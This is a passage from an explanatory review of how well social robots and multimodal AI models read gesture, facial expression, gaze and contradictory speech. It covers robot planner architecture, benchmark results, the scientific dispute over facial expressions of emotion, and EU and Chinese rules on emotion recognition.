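# Whether robots can read gesture, facial expression and contradictory speech well enough to act within human norms

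## The steps from a person's signals to a robot's conduct

Social robots interact directly with people in places such as homes, hospitals and shops. People often communicate without words, by pointing, frowning, going quiet or looking away, and they sometimes say one thing while doing another. A social cue is any perceptible behaviour from which others infer a person's state or intention, such as a glance, a gesture or a tone of voice. Each cue comes through a channel, which can be words, voice, face or body. A social robot has to use these cues to act in ways people find acceptable, and how reliably it must do so depends on how serious a mistake would be for them.

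### A resident and her tray

A robot in a care home comes to clear a resident's lunch tray. She says "I'm fine, take it away", but she is holding on to the tray and looking at the door. The robot needs four steps to get from these signals to a sensible action.

The robot has to perceive her words, her hands on the tray, the direction of her eyes, and her prosody, which is the pitch, loudness, rhythm and pauses of her speech. Here these cues disagree, because she gives up the tray in words but keeps hold of it. This disagreement is called incongruence.

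The robot then has to infer what she means, which even a perfect recording of the scene would not settle. Pragmatics is the study of how speakers mean something beyond or different from the literal meaning of their words. She may want to finish her pudding without being a bother. She may be expecting a visitor and want the robot to leave. Or her hands may just be resting there, and she means exactly what she said.

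Even if the robot correctly infers that the resident has not finished eating, it still has to identify the social norms that determine what it may do. A social norm is a shared expectation about permissible behaviour in a group, which members maintain by reacting to breaches. A reaction that marks behaviour as a breach is a sanction, and it can be anything from a frown to a formal penalty. Perhaps the staff of this home never take a plate out of a resident's hands, but the kitchen staff also want every tray back by one o'clock. Normative competence is the ability to infer what a group permits from its members' behaviour and sanctions, and to act accordingly.

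Finally, the robot has to choose whether to take the tray, wait, ask, come back later or fetch a nurse. One way to score this choice is joint success, the share of trials in which an agent reaches its goal without breaking a norm. A robot fails on this measure if it breaks a norm by tugging the tray free, or if it keeps waiting and never gets the tray.

Any one of these steps can go wrong while the others go right:

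- The camera image dates from just before her hands closed on the tray. The robot reasons impeccably from what it has, and takes the tray.
- The robot registers the grip and the glance, treats both as accidental, and goes by the words.
- It works out that she is still eating, but applies the kitchen's one o'clock rule where the staff would have let her finish.
- It gets all of that right and decides to ask, then asks so loudly that the whole dining room turns round.

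In most of these cases, an onlooker sees a robot take a tray from a woman who wanted to keep it, but the repairs have little in common. A better camera, for example, won't fix a robot that has the wrong rule. Good conduct is also weak evidence that the robot read her correctly, because a robot whose gripper stalls against her hold will leave the tray where it is without having inferred anything about her.

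### From camera and microphone to movement

Current designs tend to divide the work between a large model that reasons slowly and smaller controllers that move the body quickly. The large model is multimodal, meaning it takes images, video or sound as input as well as text. It often also serves as the planner, which turns a goal and an observation into a sequence of actions for the robot. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, call Google's planner a "high-level brain" that passes motor control to a separate vision-language-action model, which converts images and an instruction into movements.

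Google's *Robotics with streaming*, a guide for developers who connect a robot to that planner, gives enough detail to trace the tray example through the system. The robot's software sends the model camera images, at most one a second, along with raw microphone sound and any text. The developer lists the robot's abilities (navigate, grasp, speak) beforehand, each with a name, a description and its parameters. The model replies with text or a request for one of those abilities. The software carries out the request and reports the result, and the model picks the next action. For physical actions, the guide tells developers to make the model wait until the robot has finished before choosing the next step. A separate text-to-speech program produces the speech.

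New camera images don't prompt the model to reason again unless text or sound comes with them. Google therefore suggests a "heartbeat", a short written prompt sent every second with the latest image. Google's sample prompt has the model check whether the current step is progressing or complete and whether the robot has achieved the overall goal. It includes no question about the person, though a developer could easily add one. Without such a question, a resident who silently tightens her grip does not prompt the model to reconsider what she wants.

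The lower layers run much faster. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes the control system in that company's humanoid robot, in which a small neural network issues commands to the joints 1,000 times a second. A model above it takes in data from head cameras, palm cameras and fingertip touch sensors, along with the robot's sense of its own posture. In a robot built this way, the touch sensors would probably give the earliest sign that the resident is pulling back. But the streaming interface to Google's planner accepts only sound, images and text, so that sign would reach the part of the system that reasons about people only if a developer had programmed the report that follows each action to include it.

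### What one frame a second leaves out

Frame sampling means giving a model only some of the still images in a video. One frame a second is a common rate. Google uses it as the default for all its Gemini models but warns that it may miss details in rapid motion. The rate is kept low largely to limit how much the model has to process. Models process input in small units called tokens, and a Gemini model at the higher image resolution uses 258 of them for each frame. A minute of video therefore takes about 15,500 tokens at one frame a second and about 370,000 at 24.

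What this does to a brief cue is simple arithmetic. If a cue lasts $d$ seconds and the frames are $T$ seconds apart, the chance that at least one frame catches it is

$$P = \min(1, d/T).$$

If a robot samples one frame per second, a half-second glance at the door has an even chance of appearing in a frame. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues, 2026) reports that micro-expressions, which are fleeting facial movements, last 0.25 to 0.5 seconds, so their chance is the same or lower. Even if a frame captures the glance, that frame alone can't show whether the person looked at the door before or after speaking.

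The evidence is mixed on whether giving models more frames helps. Agarwal and colleagues gave two open models video clips of emotional expressions at rates from 1 to 25 frames a second. Scores rose up to about 5 frames a second, then declined, eventually falling below the level at one frame a second. When the team shuffled the frames, specialised emotion classifiers lost about 15% of their score, while general models hardly changed, which suggests that general models treat a video as an unordered set of pictures. *LazySloth* (2026) reports something similar for short clips that included faces and conversation. On one set of conversations, a small Qwen model fell from 47.0% at one frame a second to 11.5% with every frame, while a small Gemma model's score stayed flat.

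These are mostly small or older models, and newer ones do better. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *VideoACE*, wrote 1,000 four-choice questions about fast actions such as sports and fights, where the decisive moment typically lasted 0.90 seconds. Gemini 4 Argon answered 80.8% correctly from one frame a second, and 88.1% when it could re-inspect chosen moments at up to 24 frames a second. Sparse frames hurt the counting of repeated actions most. Every model got fewer than half of those questions right on a single pass, but a second look raised Gemini 3.6 Flash from 36.9% to 75.0%.

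So strong models can use the extra frames, provided they choose which ones. It is less clear how much this helps a robot at a bedside, because the clips in VideoACE had no sound and were not about conversation. Looking again also takes time, and it raised Argon's bill for the whole test from about \$13 to \$72. It also requires denser footage than the one-frame-a-second stream to Google's robot planner, so a developer would have to store the video on the robot and give the model another tool to retrieve it.

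### What a transcript leaves out

Speech can reach a model as sound or as a transcript. The transcript of the resident's sentence is the same five words whether she says them brightly or close to tears. *The Social Gaze of LLMs* (Liu, Rabbani and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 176 published systems that use a language model to interpret human behaviour. Of these, 109 took in video and 89 took in sound, but earlier stages of processing usually converted both before the language model received them. Most of the timing and prosody is lost in that conversion. Text was an input to the language model in 171 systems and the only input in 77.

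*Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026) measures the loss with a speech model built to receive a transcript and a separate encoding of prosody. When the researchers removed the prosody, the model's average score on a test of audio understanding fell from 64.8% to 38.1%, but its answers to questions about content were hardly worse. A developer who checks only whether a robot got the words right would not notice the drop.

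Giving the model real sound doesn't guarantee that it will use tone either. In *Heard but Not Heeded*, Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026) used recordings of the same sentences spoken in seven styles, including happy, sad, laughing and whispering. They trained a simple classifier to identify the style from the internal activity of four open audio models. At the best layers it was right 82–85% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. Yet when the researchers asked three of the models to describe the tone, the answers were right only 20%, 23% and 54% of the time. One model called "Go to hell!" angry in all seven styles, including the laughing one. The most accurate of the three had also been trained to generate speech, and Koduru and colleagues credit that training for its higher accuracy. These are small models and larger ones may well do better, but in the tray example, giving the robot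 a microphone doesn't ensure that the resident's tone affects what it does.

### How researchers score these abilities

Almost every figure above comes from a benchmark. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) defines one as a combination of test data and a performance metric that a research community shares to compare models. Unlike the answers to arithmetic problems, the right answers for social behaviour are open to dispute, and usually a handful of annotators decide them by watching the material and labelling it.

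For *Social Human Robot Embodied Conversation (SHREC) Dataset*, Lee, Kim and colleagues collected 403 videos of people talking with Jibo, a small tabletop robot, in dormitories, homes and similar settings. Three trained undergraduates marked the moments where the robot made a social error or showed social competence, explained why, and, for errors, suggested what the robot should have done instead. When more than one of them labelled the same moment, they agreed 91.3% of the time.

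Raw agreement can flatter, though. Two annotators who each label 90% of clips "fine" at random will agree on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A score of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Lee and colleagues report 0.76, which is high for judgements of this kind. But the annotators had met several times to discuss the hard cases, so their labels reflect what three people came to agree on. The researchers also warn that conversational norms vary between cultures and with neurodivergent styles of communication.

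Accuracy, the plain share of correct answers, misleads when one answer is rare. Say that in 10 clips out of 100 the resident wants to keep her tray. A model that always answers "take it" is right 90% of the time and useless to those ten people. The F1 score is a measure of classification that combines how many cases are found with how many of the finds are right. With recall $R$ for the share of real cases the model finds, and precision $P$ for the share of its finds that are right,

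$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

This model's F1 is 0 for the residents who want to keep their trays. Its macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of all classes with equal weight, is about 0.47, a much fairer measure of the model than its 90% accuracy.

These numbers mean little without a human baseline, the score people reach on the same test under stated conditions. In SHREC, human annotators who took the models' test were 77% accurate at judging whether a clip contained a social error, a yes-or-no question. The best of 18 models was 55% accurate. Those models are now several generations old. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the original labels came from people watching video, while many of the models received a transcript and 15 still images.

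People do not score 100% on such tests (the human score here was 77%) because the right answers are other people's opinions. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) checked nine common benchmarks and found that participants agreed with the official answer only 69.7% of the time on average. The human score also depends on who takes the test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working with the same instructions and tools as the model. Annotators trained in a project's own definitions are a different comparison group, and a model that beats one group may not beat the other.

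Most of the evidence on how machines handle social cues comes from testing models on recordings rather than from robots at work. In the review by Liu and colleagues, 57% of the systems only observed, typically by interpreting recorded behaviour, and just 35 of the 176 took an active part in an interaction. SHREC is more realistic than most because its clips show real people with a real robot, but the models judged those conversations after they were over. Tests on recordings can't show how a person would react to what the robot does next, such as a resident tightening her grip when it reaches for the tray.

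## Facial expressions and what they show about feeling

Suppose the resident lowers her brows as the robot reaches her table. An onlooker would probably label the movement "angry". She may well be angry, but she may also be in pain or straining to hear the robot over the noise of the dining room. Her expression also sends a message to whoever is watching, perhaps "leave that alone". Most tests of emotion recognition measure whether a system gives the same label as an onlooker, but people then describe the result as if it measured the feeling.

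### From muscle movements to labels

Researchers describe facial movements with action units, numbered codes for small visible movements that are each tied to one muscle or a small group of muscles. Unit 1 stands for raising the inner corners of the eyebrows, for example, and unit 4 for lowering them. The codes belong to the Facial Action Coding System, which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978, and they describe only movement, not emotion. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reports that human coders train for many weeks and then work slowly through a video frame by frame.

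Software can do some of this coding. On posed, well-lit, front-facing laboratory photographs, it matches expert coders about 99% of the time if its training images came from the same collection, and about 90% if they came from another. On everyday images, the kind a robot in a dining room would get, agreement fell below 83% in a 2017 contest between 38 algorithms, with an F1 score under 0.65. Those algorithms are old, and today's are very likely better.

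A traditional recogniser then maps combinations of units to a word. Yu Li, who leads a robotics team at Huazhong University of Science and Technology, gave two examples to the Chinese news service ECNS. Raised cheeks, upturned lip corners and an open mouth count as happiness, while furrowed brows, tightened eyelids and a tense mouth count as anger. The mapping can be written as rules, but usually a classifier learns it from faces that people have labelled. A multimodal model typically goes straight from the image to a word without identifying units, which makes it harder to check what the model relied on.

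In both designs, the labels generally come from observers. For *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, a study across North America, Europe and Japan, 3,293 online raters sorted 324,947 clips of about two seconds each into 42 categories, including awe, doubt and nostalgia. Two raters judged each clip. A model trained on such data would learn how strangers label a face after seeing it for about two seconds.

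### What psychologists disagree about

Ekman argues that a few basic emotions each have their own evolved facial expression, which people everywhere make and recognise. His best-known evidence comes from the Fore people of Papua New Guinea. He read them short emotional stories and asked them to show how their faces would look. American students then watched videos of nine of them and chose from six emotion words. Barrett and colleagues recount that the students picked the intended word 73% of the time for happiness, 68% for sadness, 51% for anger and 46% for disgust, but only 27% for surprise and 18% for fear, which was no better than guessing.

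Experiments in which people match photographs of posed faces to words from a list give higher figures. Westerners choose the expected word about 85% of the time, according to Barrett, but she says this agreement disappears when the test is changed slightly. Her critics reply that she attacks a stronger claim than they make. The psychologist Keltner and a co-author point out that Darwin thought only a specific set of expressions was universal. Researchers who side with Ekman also accept considerable variation around the standard face for each emotion, Scientific American reports.

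Barrett and colleagues hold that faces are weak evidence of emotion and that their meaning depends heavily on context. They reason that if a scowl were *the* expression of anger, angry people would usually scowl (reliability), people who weren't angry would seldom scowl (specificity), and both would hold across situations and cultures (generalisability). They find weak support for reliability and very little data on specificity. On generalisability, they find no study that measured the spontaneous expressions of people in remote cultures during emotional events. They also report that people asked to show anger produce something close to the textbook face, while people in the middle of an emotional episode often don't, so a collection of posed faces may mostly record what people believe about expressions. Northeastern Global News's *You can't determine emotion from someone's facial movements–and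 neither can AI* describes a study in which famous actors portrayed the same emotion with many different facial movements, and similar movements did not reliably go with the same emotion.

Alan Fridlund, another psychologist, argues that expressions signal intent toward other people, so that people smile to invite and scowl to warn, whatever they feel. Barrett and colleagues describe two studies of winning judo fighters that fit this view well. In one, only 8 of 55 winners gave a "Duchenne" smile, the kind that wrinkles the eyes and supposedly shows real happiness, and all eight were interacting with someone at the time. In the other, 25 of 119 smiled this way. Facing an audience predicted these smiles better than the happiness the fighters reported, though they had all just won, so their happiness probably varied too little to predict much. There is also evidence from the Trobriand Islanders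 of Papua New Guinea, who read the wide-eyed gasping face, the textbook sign of fear, as a threat.

Fridlund's account is useful for a robot because, if the resident's frown means "stop", the robot can stop without working out whether she is angry or in pain. It would still need to find out which if she might need a nurse.

### How often the expected face appears

Barrett and colleagues relied on a meta-analysis that pooled 47 studies and 3,599 people. On average, people made the expected face in 19% of emotional episodes, ranging from 15% to 25% depending on the emotion. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, later put the average at 13% for complete expressions and 23% when partial ones also counted. The correlation between the strength of the feeling and the strength of the expression was 0.30. They concluded that the six classic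 emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted faces.

Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions Do Reliably Co-Occur With Predicted Facial Signals*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same data, putting the association at up to 1.5 times the size of the average effect in social psychology. Both sides can be right because they are answering different questions. A correlation of 0.30 is respectable evidence that feelings and facial expressions are connected, but differences in feeling then account for only about 9% of the variation in expression (0.30 squared), which is very little to go on when judging one person at one moment.

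The largest study on the universalist side was done outside the laboratory. In *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, Cowen and Keltner (2020) used neural networks to identify 16 kinds of expression and the occasions on which they occurred, such as weddings or sporting competitions, in 6 million videos from 144 countries. Each expression was associated with particular occasions, and 70% of this pattern held across 12 regions of the world.

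This is strong evidence that facial expressions vary with social situations in similar ways in many places, but it is weaker evidence about feeling, because nobody recorded what the people in the videos felt. Barrett and colleagues had already objected that studies of this type measure agreement between observers, which researchers too often call accuracy. The result also fits Fridlund's view that expressions are signals to other people, since people at weddings and matches have many others to signal to.

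*Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* partly answers the objection. Tens of thousands of people in six countries mimicked facial expressions and reported what their own expressions meant to them. A neural network trained to ignore participants' appearance and surroundings found 28 distinct dimensions of expression, with 63% preserved in meaning across the countries. The labels came from the people making the expressions rather than from strangers, but the expressions were still posed.

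### The chance that a scowl means anger

The figures above give the chance that someone with a certain feeling makes a certain face. A robot that sees the face needs the reverse, the chance that the person has the feeling. Bayes' rule converts one into the other, but it also requires knowing how common the feeling is and how often people make that face without it.

Take some illustrative numbers. Say that 5% of the people in view are angry, that 30% of angry people scowl, and that 10% of everyone else does too. The 30% lies between two published figures. Barrett gave about 25% in the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, and about 35%, counting partial scowls, in an article excerpted on Jerz's Literacy Weblog as *Darwin Was Wrong*. The other two numbers are invented, and for the 10% there is little choice, because most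 studies don't report how often people make the face without the emotion. Then

$$P(\text{angry} \mid \text{scowl}) = \frac{0.30 \times 0.05}{0.30 \times 0.05 + 0.10 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.015}{0.110} \approx 0.14.$$

In a hypothetical crowd of 1,000, 50 people are angry and 15 of them are scowling. Another 95 people are scowling because they are concentrating, squinting or have indigestion. A scowl is some evidence of anger, since it raises the chance that a person is angry from 5% to 14%. But a robot that treated every scowler as angry would be wrong about six times out of seven, and would miss the 35 angry people who weren't scowling.

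The calculation assumes that the robot detects scowls perfectly. If it catches 90% of them and wrongly reports one on 10% of other faces, the chance that a reported scowl means anger drops to about 9%. Better vision can raise that to at most 14%. Context helps more. If the robot has just dropped someone's dinner and half the people in view are angry, a scowl means anger 75% of the time.

### How well current systems label faces

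*Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 multimodal models on 11,072 photographs from four standard collections. The models had to choose from a list of emotion words. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got 61.55% right, compared with 12.5% to 14.3% for random guessing. Several models passed 70% on the two easier collections, but no model scored above about 50% on either of the harder two.

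Accuracy varied widely between emotions. Most models scored above 80% on happiness, while the best scores were about 43% on fear and 20% on contempt. GPT-5 scored only 23% overall because it kept answering "neutral". Zhang and colleagues attribute this to blurry images, but that probably doesn't fully explain it, since GPT-5 did equally badly on a collection where some much smaller models exceeded 70%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and their successors may well do better. A small model that the researchers trained for the task already beat both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

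Tahboub, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialFusion*, trained three small open models on several social tasks. Even after this training, the models reached only 43% to 53% accuracy on AffectNet, one of the harder face collections, compared with 92% to 99% on pictures of hand gestures. Tahboub and colleagues found that the usual training on paired images and text damages a model's ability to represent social detail. Some of the gap probably also comes from the labels, because people disagree much less about whether a hand is making a peace sign than about whether a face shows contempt.

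According to ECNS, a system from Yu's team in Wuhan identifies seven basic categories (six emotions and neutral) with 95% accuracy in real-world scenarios, and 15 compound ones, such as "happily surprised", with 70%. It looks for the dominant emotion first and then for traces of a second. For instance, a frown with tightened eyelids suggests anger, and a slightly raised lower lip suggests some disgust as well. The news report doesn't describe the test faces or who labelled them, so the 95% can't be compared with the 62% from Zhang and colleagues. The system already serves as a psychological consultant in dozens of Chinese schools and is being tried as a companion for older people living alone.

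How a robot misreads faces matters as much as how often. In *Using a Social Robot to Evaluate Facial Expressions in the Wild*, an older recogniser tested on a robot mistook most neutral faces for angry ones in one session, where human experts did much better. A robot with that fault would often apologise to people who were not upset, while one that defaulted to "neutral", as GPT-5 did, would carry on as normal when someone was distressed.

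None of these scores shows whether the person in the picture felt the labelled emotion, or what they wanted from whoever was looking. The models are also limited by the labels they can choose from. Kaulard, Cunningham and colleagues (2012) complained in *The MPI Facial Expression Database* that most face collections contained only emotional expressions, not the conversational ones people use to steer a conversation. Recognizing a look of "I didn't catch that" is probably more useful to a service robot than recognizing contempt, but a model that chooses between seven or eight emotions has no label for it. A photograph also can't show that a smile came with an angry sentence.

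### Whose face it is

According to Barrett and colleagues, quickly raising the eyebrows is a greeting between friends in Europe and the United States, but it can mean "yes" in Samoa and is an impolite way for adults to greet each other in Japan. In *Convolutional neural networks reveal differences in action units of facial expressions*, Inagaki, Ito and colleagues (2022) found that faces in collections made in different countries show the same emotion with different action units (facial movements). A recogniser trained on faces from one country may therefore rely on the wrong movements in another.

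Age can also make facial expressions harder to interpret. In an early study, researchers gave seven-month-old babies a cookie, took it away, and interpreted the babies' scowls as anger. One of the researchers, Joseph Campos, and his team later concluded that the scowls showed distress in general. Babies can't tell an observer who has misread them, and neither can some people with advanced dementia. Parkinson's disease often reduces facial movement, so a robot might record a delighted resident as neutral.

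Even healthy faces differ in their anatomy, and some people lack parts of certain facial muscles. Asking people what they feel is an imperfect check, because those with alexithymia have trouble putting their feelings into words. Autistic people may express feelings in ways that other people misread, and a model trained on onlookers' labels would learn the same misreadings. Barrett and colleagues note that treatment plans for autistic people often include lessons in recognising the standard expressions, but that this training carries over poorly to everyday life. Machines trained on pictures of these expressions may have the same difficulty.

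### The law on emotion recognition

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical and safety uses. The European Commission's *Recital 44*, part of the Act's preamble, gives the reasons for the ban. It cites serious concerns about the science, because expressions vary between cultures, between situations and within a single person. The main shortcomings it lists are limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability, which correspond to the three tests that Barrett and colleagues applied. The rest of the recital, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 44 Risks and limits of emotion-recognising AI systems*, adds the intrusiveness of the technology and the imbalance of power between employers and workers, or schools and pupils, objections that would apply even if the systems became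 accurate.

Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses* explains that, under the Commission's guidelines on the ban, detecting a smile is not emotion recognition, but concluding that the person is happy is. The legal definition, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 18*, covers intentions as well as emotions, so a developer couldn't avoid the ban by adopting Fridlund's theory. The definition applies only to inferences from biometric data, such as faces and voices, and excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue.

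CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices* lists further uses that remain legal, including detecting emotion in written text and tracking call-centre customers' emotions by voice. The exception for medical and safety uses is narrow. A system that looks for burnout or depression among employees is still illegal, according to Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025).

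In a care home, this probably means that a robot may infer the emotions of residents but not of staff. Residents are in much the same position as the call centre's customers, so the robot may try to judge from a resident's face whether she is upset. Using the same camera to judge whether a nurse is irritated with it would be inferring a worker's emotions at work. The robot could still register that the nurse is frowning and back away, as long as it drew no conclusion about her mood.

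The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus package. The Slovenian regulator's summary, AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, lists new bans on AI-generated intimate images without consent and on child sexual abuse material, but no change to the ban on emotion recognition. Paul, Weiss's *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* notes that the package postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, which include emotion recognition in permitted settings, to 2 December 2027. Those rules will therefore not apply to the care-home robot's readings of its residents until then.

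China's regulators worried instead that people would become dependent on AI companions or come to harm while talking to them. The draft *Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services* (Cyberspace Administration of China, 2025) would have required providers to be able to recognise a user's state, to assess the user's emotions and dependence on the service, and to step in when they found extreme emotion or addiction. If a user spoke of suicide, a human would have had to take over the conversation.

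The final text, in force since 15 July 2026, is milder. The Cyberspace Administration of China dropped the explicit duty to assess emotions and the requirement for a human to take over. Article 13 now requires providers to identify risks to users' safety. When they discover extreme mood swings, they must respond with calming content and encouragement to seek help. When a life is in danger, they must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Xinhua (2026), the state news agency, describes this as a requirement to detect emotional distress. That goes a little beyond the wording of Article 13, but a provider can hardly respond to distress without looking for it, and the mandatory safety assessment covers how well it identifies users in extreme situations.

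The measures apply only to services that offer continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins's *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists customer service, work assistants and education among the exclusions. The measures would not cover a robot that only collects trays, but they would probably cover a companion robot for older people. It is less clear whether they would cover the Wuhan team's school consultant, which works in education but listens to pupils' troubles. The EU ban would probably cover it unless it qualified as a medical use.

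The Chinese measures don't specify which channel a provider must use to notice distress. A companion that reads only what its users type could comply, and it would also fall outside the European ban because it uses no biometric data.

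## Gestures, gaze and posture

The resident grips her tray, looks at the door, and might lean back as the robot reaches toward her. Some movements like these are gestures, which people make to communicate, and others aren't meant to communicate anything. A robot has to tell the two apart before it can work out what a gesture means. The other information it needs depends on the kind of gesture.

### Kinds of gesture

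An emblem is a gesture with a fixed meaning in a particular community, such as a nod or a thumbs-up. It can stand in for a word, and outsiders have to learn it like one. Tahboub and colleagues' tests suggest that recognising the hand shape is the easy part. A robot can't work out the meaning from the shape alone, because the same thumbs-up means approval in the United States and is traditionally an insult in Iran.

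*Mind the Gesture* (Yerukola, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems on 25 gestures across 85 countries. Image generators were better at catching offensive gestures in American settings than elsewhere, while language models flagged too many gestures as offensive. Vision-language models tended to default to American conventions, for example when suggesting a gesture for wishing someone luck. The problem is harder in a care home, where staff and residents may come from many countries, so a robot can't infer from the home's location whose convention applies.

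Pointing is a deictic gesture, one that directs attention to something nearby, so the observer has to find the target. Cao, Virupaksha and colleagues, in *SocialGesture*, follow the psychologist David McNeill in distinguishing four deictic gestures: pointing, showing, giving and reaching. They differ mainly in the person's intention. If the resident lifts her tray toward the robot, she may be showing it that there is pudding left or giving it the tray. The robot should take the tray only if she is giving it.

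Depicting gestures represent something that isn't there. Someone may make a circle with her fingers for a round object (an iconic gesture), or roll a hand in the air to mean "again and again" (a metaphoric one). The observer has to work out what the gesture represents, usually from the words that go with it. Beats are rhythmic movements that stress parts of a sentence. They mean little by themselves, so a robot mostly has to avoid mistaking them for something else, such as a signal to go away when a resident chops the air while complaining about the soup.

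### Seeing a gesture and knowing what it means

Cao and colleagues collected 9,889 short clips of deictic gestures, such as pointing, in groups, mostly from people playing social games. Given four options, the best model named the type of gesture correctly 82% of the time. Models were much worse at choosing which marked region of the image a gesture was aimed at. The best scored 29%, compared with 19% for guessing. Extra training raised one small model from 10% to 51% on this task but made it far worse at noticing whether there was a gesture at all. These models date from early 2025 or before.

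*MIMEQA*, by Li, Tjandrasuwita and colleagues, tests the understanding of depicting gestures with 806 questions about 101 videos of mime artists, who act out objects and events without props or speech. People answered 86.0% of the questions correctly, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 38.3%. On questions about what the mime was pretending to hold or do, the scores were 89.8% and 28.4%. Two open models did slightly worse on those questions with the video than without it. Mime is an extreme case, since in ordinary conversation the words usually make clear what the hands are depicting.

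With posture and other body language, models risk the opposite error of finding meaning where there is none. *Mind the Motions* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) tested models against a body-language dictionary by Joe Navarro, a former FBI agent. Larger language models matched its 407 cues to their listed meanings at least as well as qualified psychologists did. The researchers then showed models short clips from films, sitcoms and reality television, including some movements with no particular meaning. OpenAI's o1 chose the right meaning 65% of the time when there was one, but recognised only 51% of the meaningless movements. An open Qwen model recognised 30% of the meaningless movements, while human experts recognised 86%.

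The models are old and the answer key is based on one man's dictionary, so the exact figures matter less than the direction of the error. A robot that made this error would always find a reason for the resident's hands being on the tray, even when they were only resting there.

### Joint attention

Suppose the resident looks at the door, points to it, and glances back at a nurse, who then looks at the door too. Both women are now attending to the door, and each knows that the other is. This is called joint attention, and infants share it with their carers before they can speak.

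No single cue in the sequence is enough to show what the resident means. Her look may be idle, she may only be stretching her arm, and the nurse may have turned because she heard the bell. A system could label each movement correctly and still miss that the resident has just asked the nurse who is coming.

*Before Words, Beyond Speech* (Huynh, Bravo-Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) presents NEST, a test built around such combinations. It has 14,024 questions and 1,208 clips, each about 12 seconds long, of young children with caregivers or other children. The clips come from YouTube, research archives and a parent-coaching programme, and annotators labelled them with the sound off. Most clips contain a moment when two people seem to look at each other or at the same thing, and about a fifth are controls without one.

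The questions come in levels. Context questions cover people's ages, the place and the main activity. Behaviour questions cover where people are looking and what someone is doing at a given second. Interpersonal questions cover who reacted to whom, how and why. A final task is to describe the interaction freely. The table gives percentage accuracy on the public clips, about 87% of the total.

| | People | Qwen3.5 27B | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
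|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context, average | 82.1 | 88.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| Behaviour, average | 92.4 | 73.7 | 69.3 | 69.4 |
| Shared attention | 93.2 | 62.0 | 60.7 | 62.0 |
| Action at a given time | 95.3 | 67.3 | 63.0 | 61.5 |
| Interpersonal, average | 86.5 | 65.8 | 68.4 | 56.5 |
| Cause of a reaction | 86.1 | 76.7 | 70.5 | 72.3 |
| Consequence of an action | 94.0 | 58.3 | 59.6 | 54.8 |

Qwen3.5 27B, the best open model, scores higher than people on context, mostly because it is better at identifying the main activity, where people scored only 67.8%. It scores well below people on behaviour. The gap there is widest on shared attention, which involves identifying whether two people are looking at each other, at the same object, or neither.

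The same model was 91.7% accurate at naming the object two people were looking at, slightly better than the human raters. But the question implied that they were looking at the same thing. When the model had to work out for itself whether they were, it scored 62.0%, not far above the 55.3% that another model scored without seeing the video. A specialised gaze model with about a ninetieth of the parameters scored slightly higher, at 64.7%.

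Detecting shared attention is easier than recognising joint attention in the full sense, because two people looking at the same television would count as sharing attention even if neither had noticed the other.

Huynh and colleagues identify three biases. The first is that models are worse at identifying what followed from an action than what caused a reaction, while people find consequences easier. They suggest that a reaction narrows down its cause (a child reaches for a toy because someone offered it), while an offer could lead to many things. But the clip shows what actually followed, so the models seem to be relying on what usually happens. Without video, Qwen3.5 27B got 60.5% of the causes right but only 42.3% of the consequences.

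Models also miss brief cues. Their median accuracy in identifying what someone was doing at a given moment was about 44% for actions shorter than a second and about 60% for actions of five seconds or more. Short actions, like the half-second glance at the door, fall within fewer of the sampled frames.

The third bias is a tendency to miss interactions between children. The models detected about 40% of one child's reactions to another, compared with 54% to 57% of reactions between a child and an adult. They missed reactions between two adults about as often as those between two children, so they seem to have trouble with pairs of similar people. Huynh and colleagues think the models use age as a shortcut to infer who is interacting with whom. If that carries over to a care home, a robot would be better at detecting an interaction when a nurse helps a resident than when two residents share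 a joke.

The models did even worse at free description. GPT-5 mini's descriptions covered 43.8% of the details in the human descriptions, and Qwen3.5 27B's covered 21.9%. The models often used generic phrases like "playing with toys".

The human scores come from five expert raters who knew the tasks well and answered 664 of the questions, so an ordinary adult might do worse. The test also included none of the strongest models of 2026. Of the 17 models, 15 were open, and the two closed ones, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, are small, cheap versions. The nearest evidence on larger models comes from tests with adults in groups.

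### Who is looking at whom

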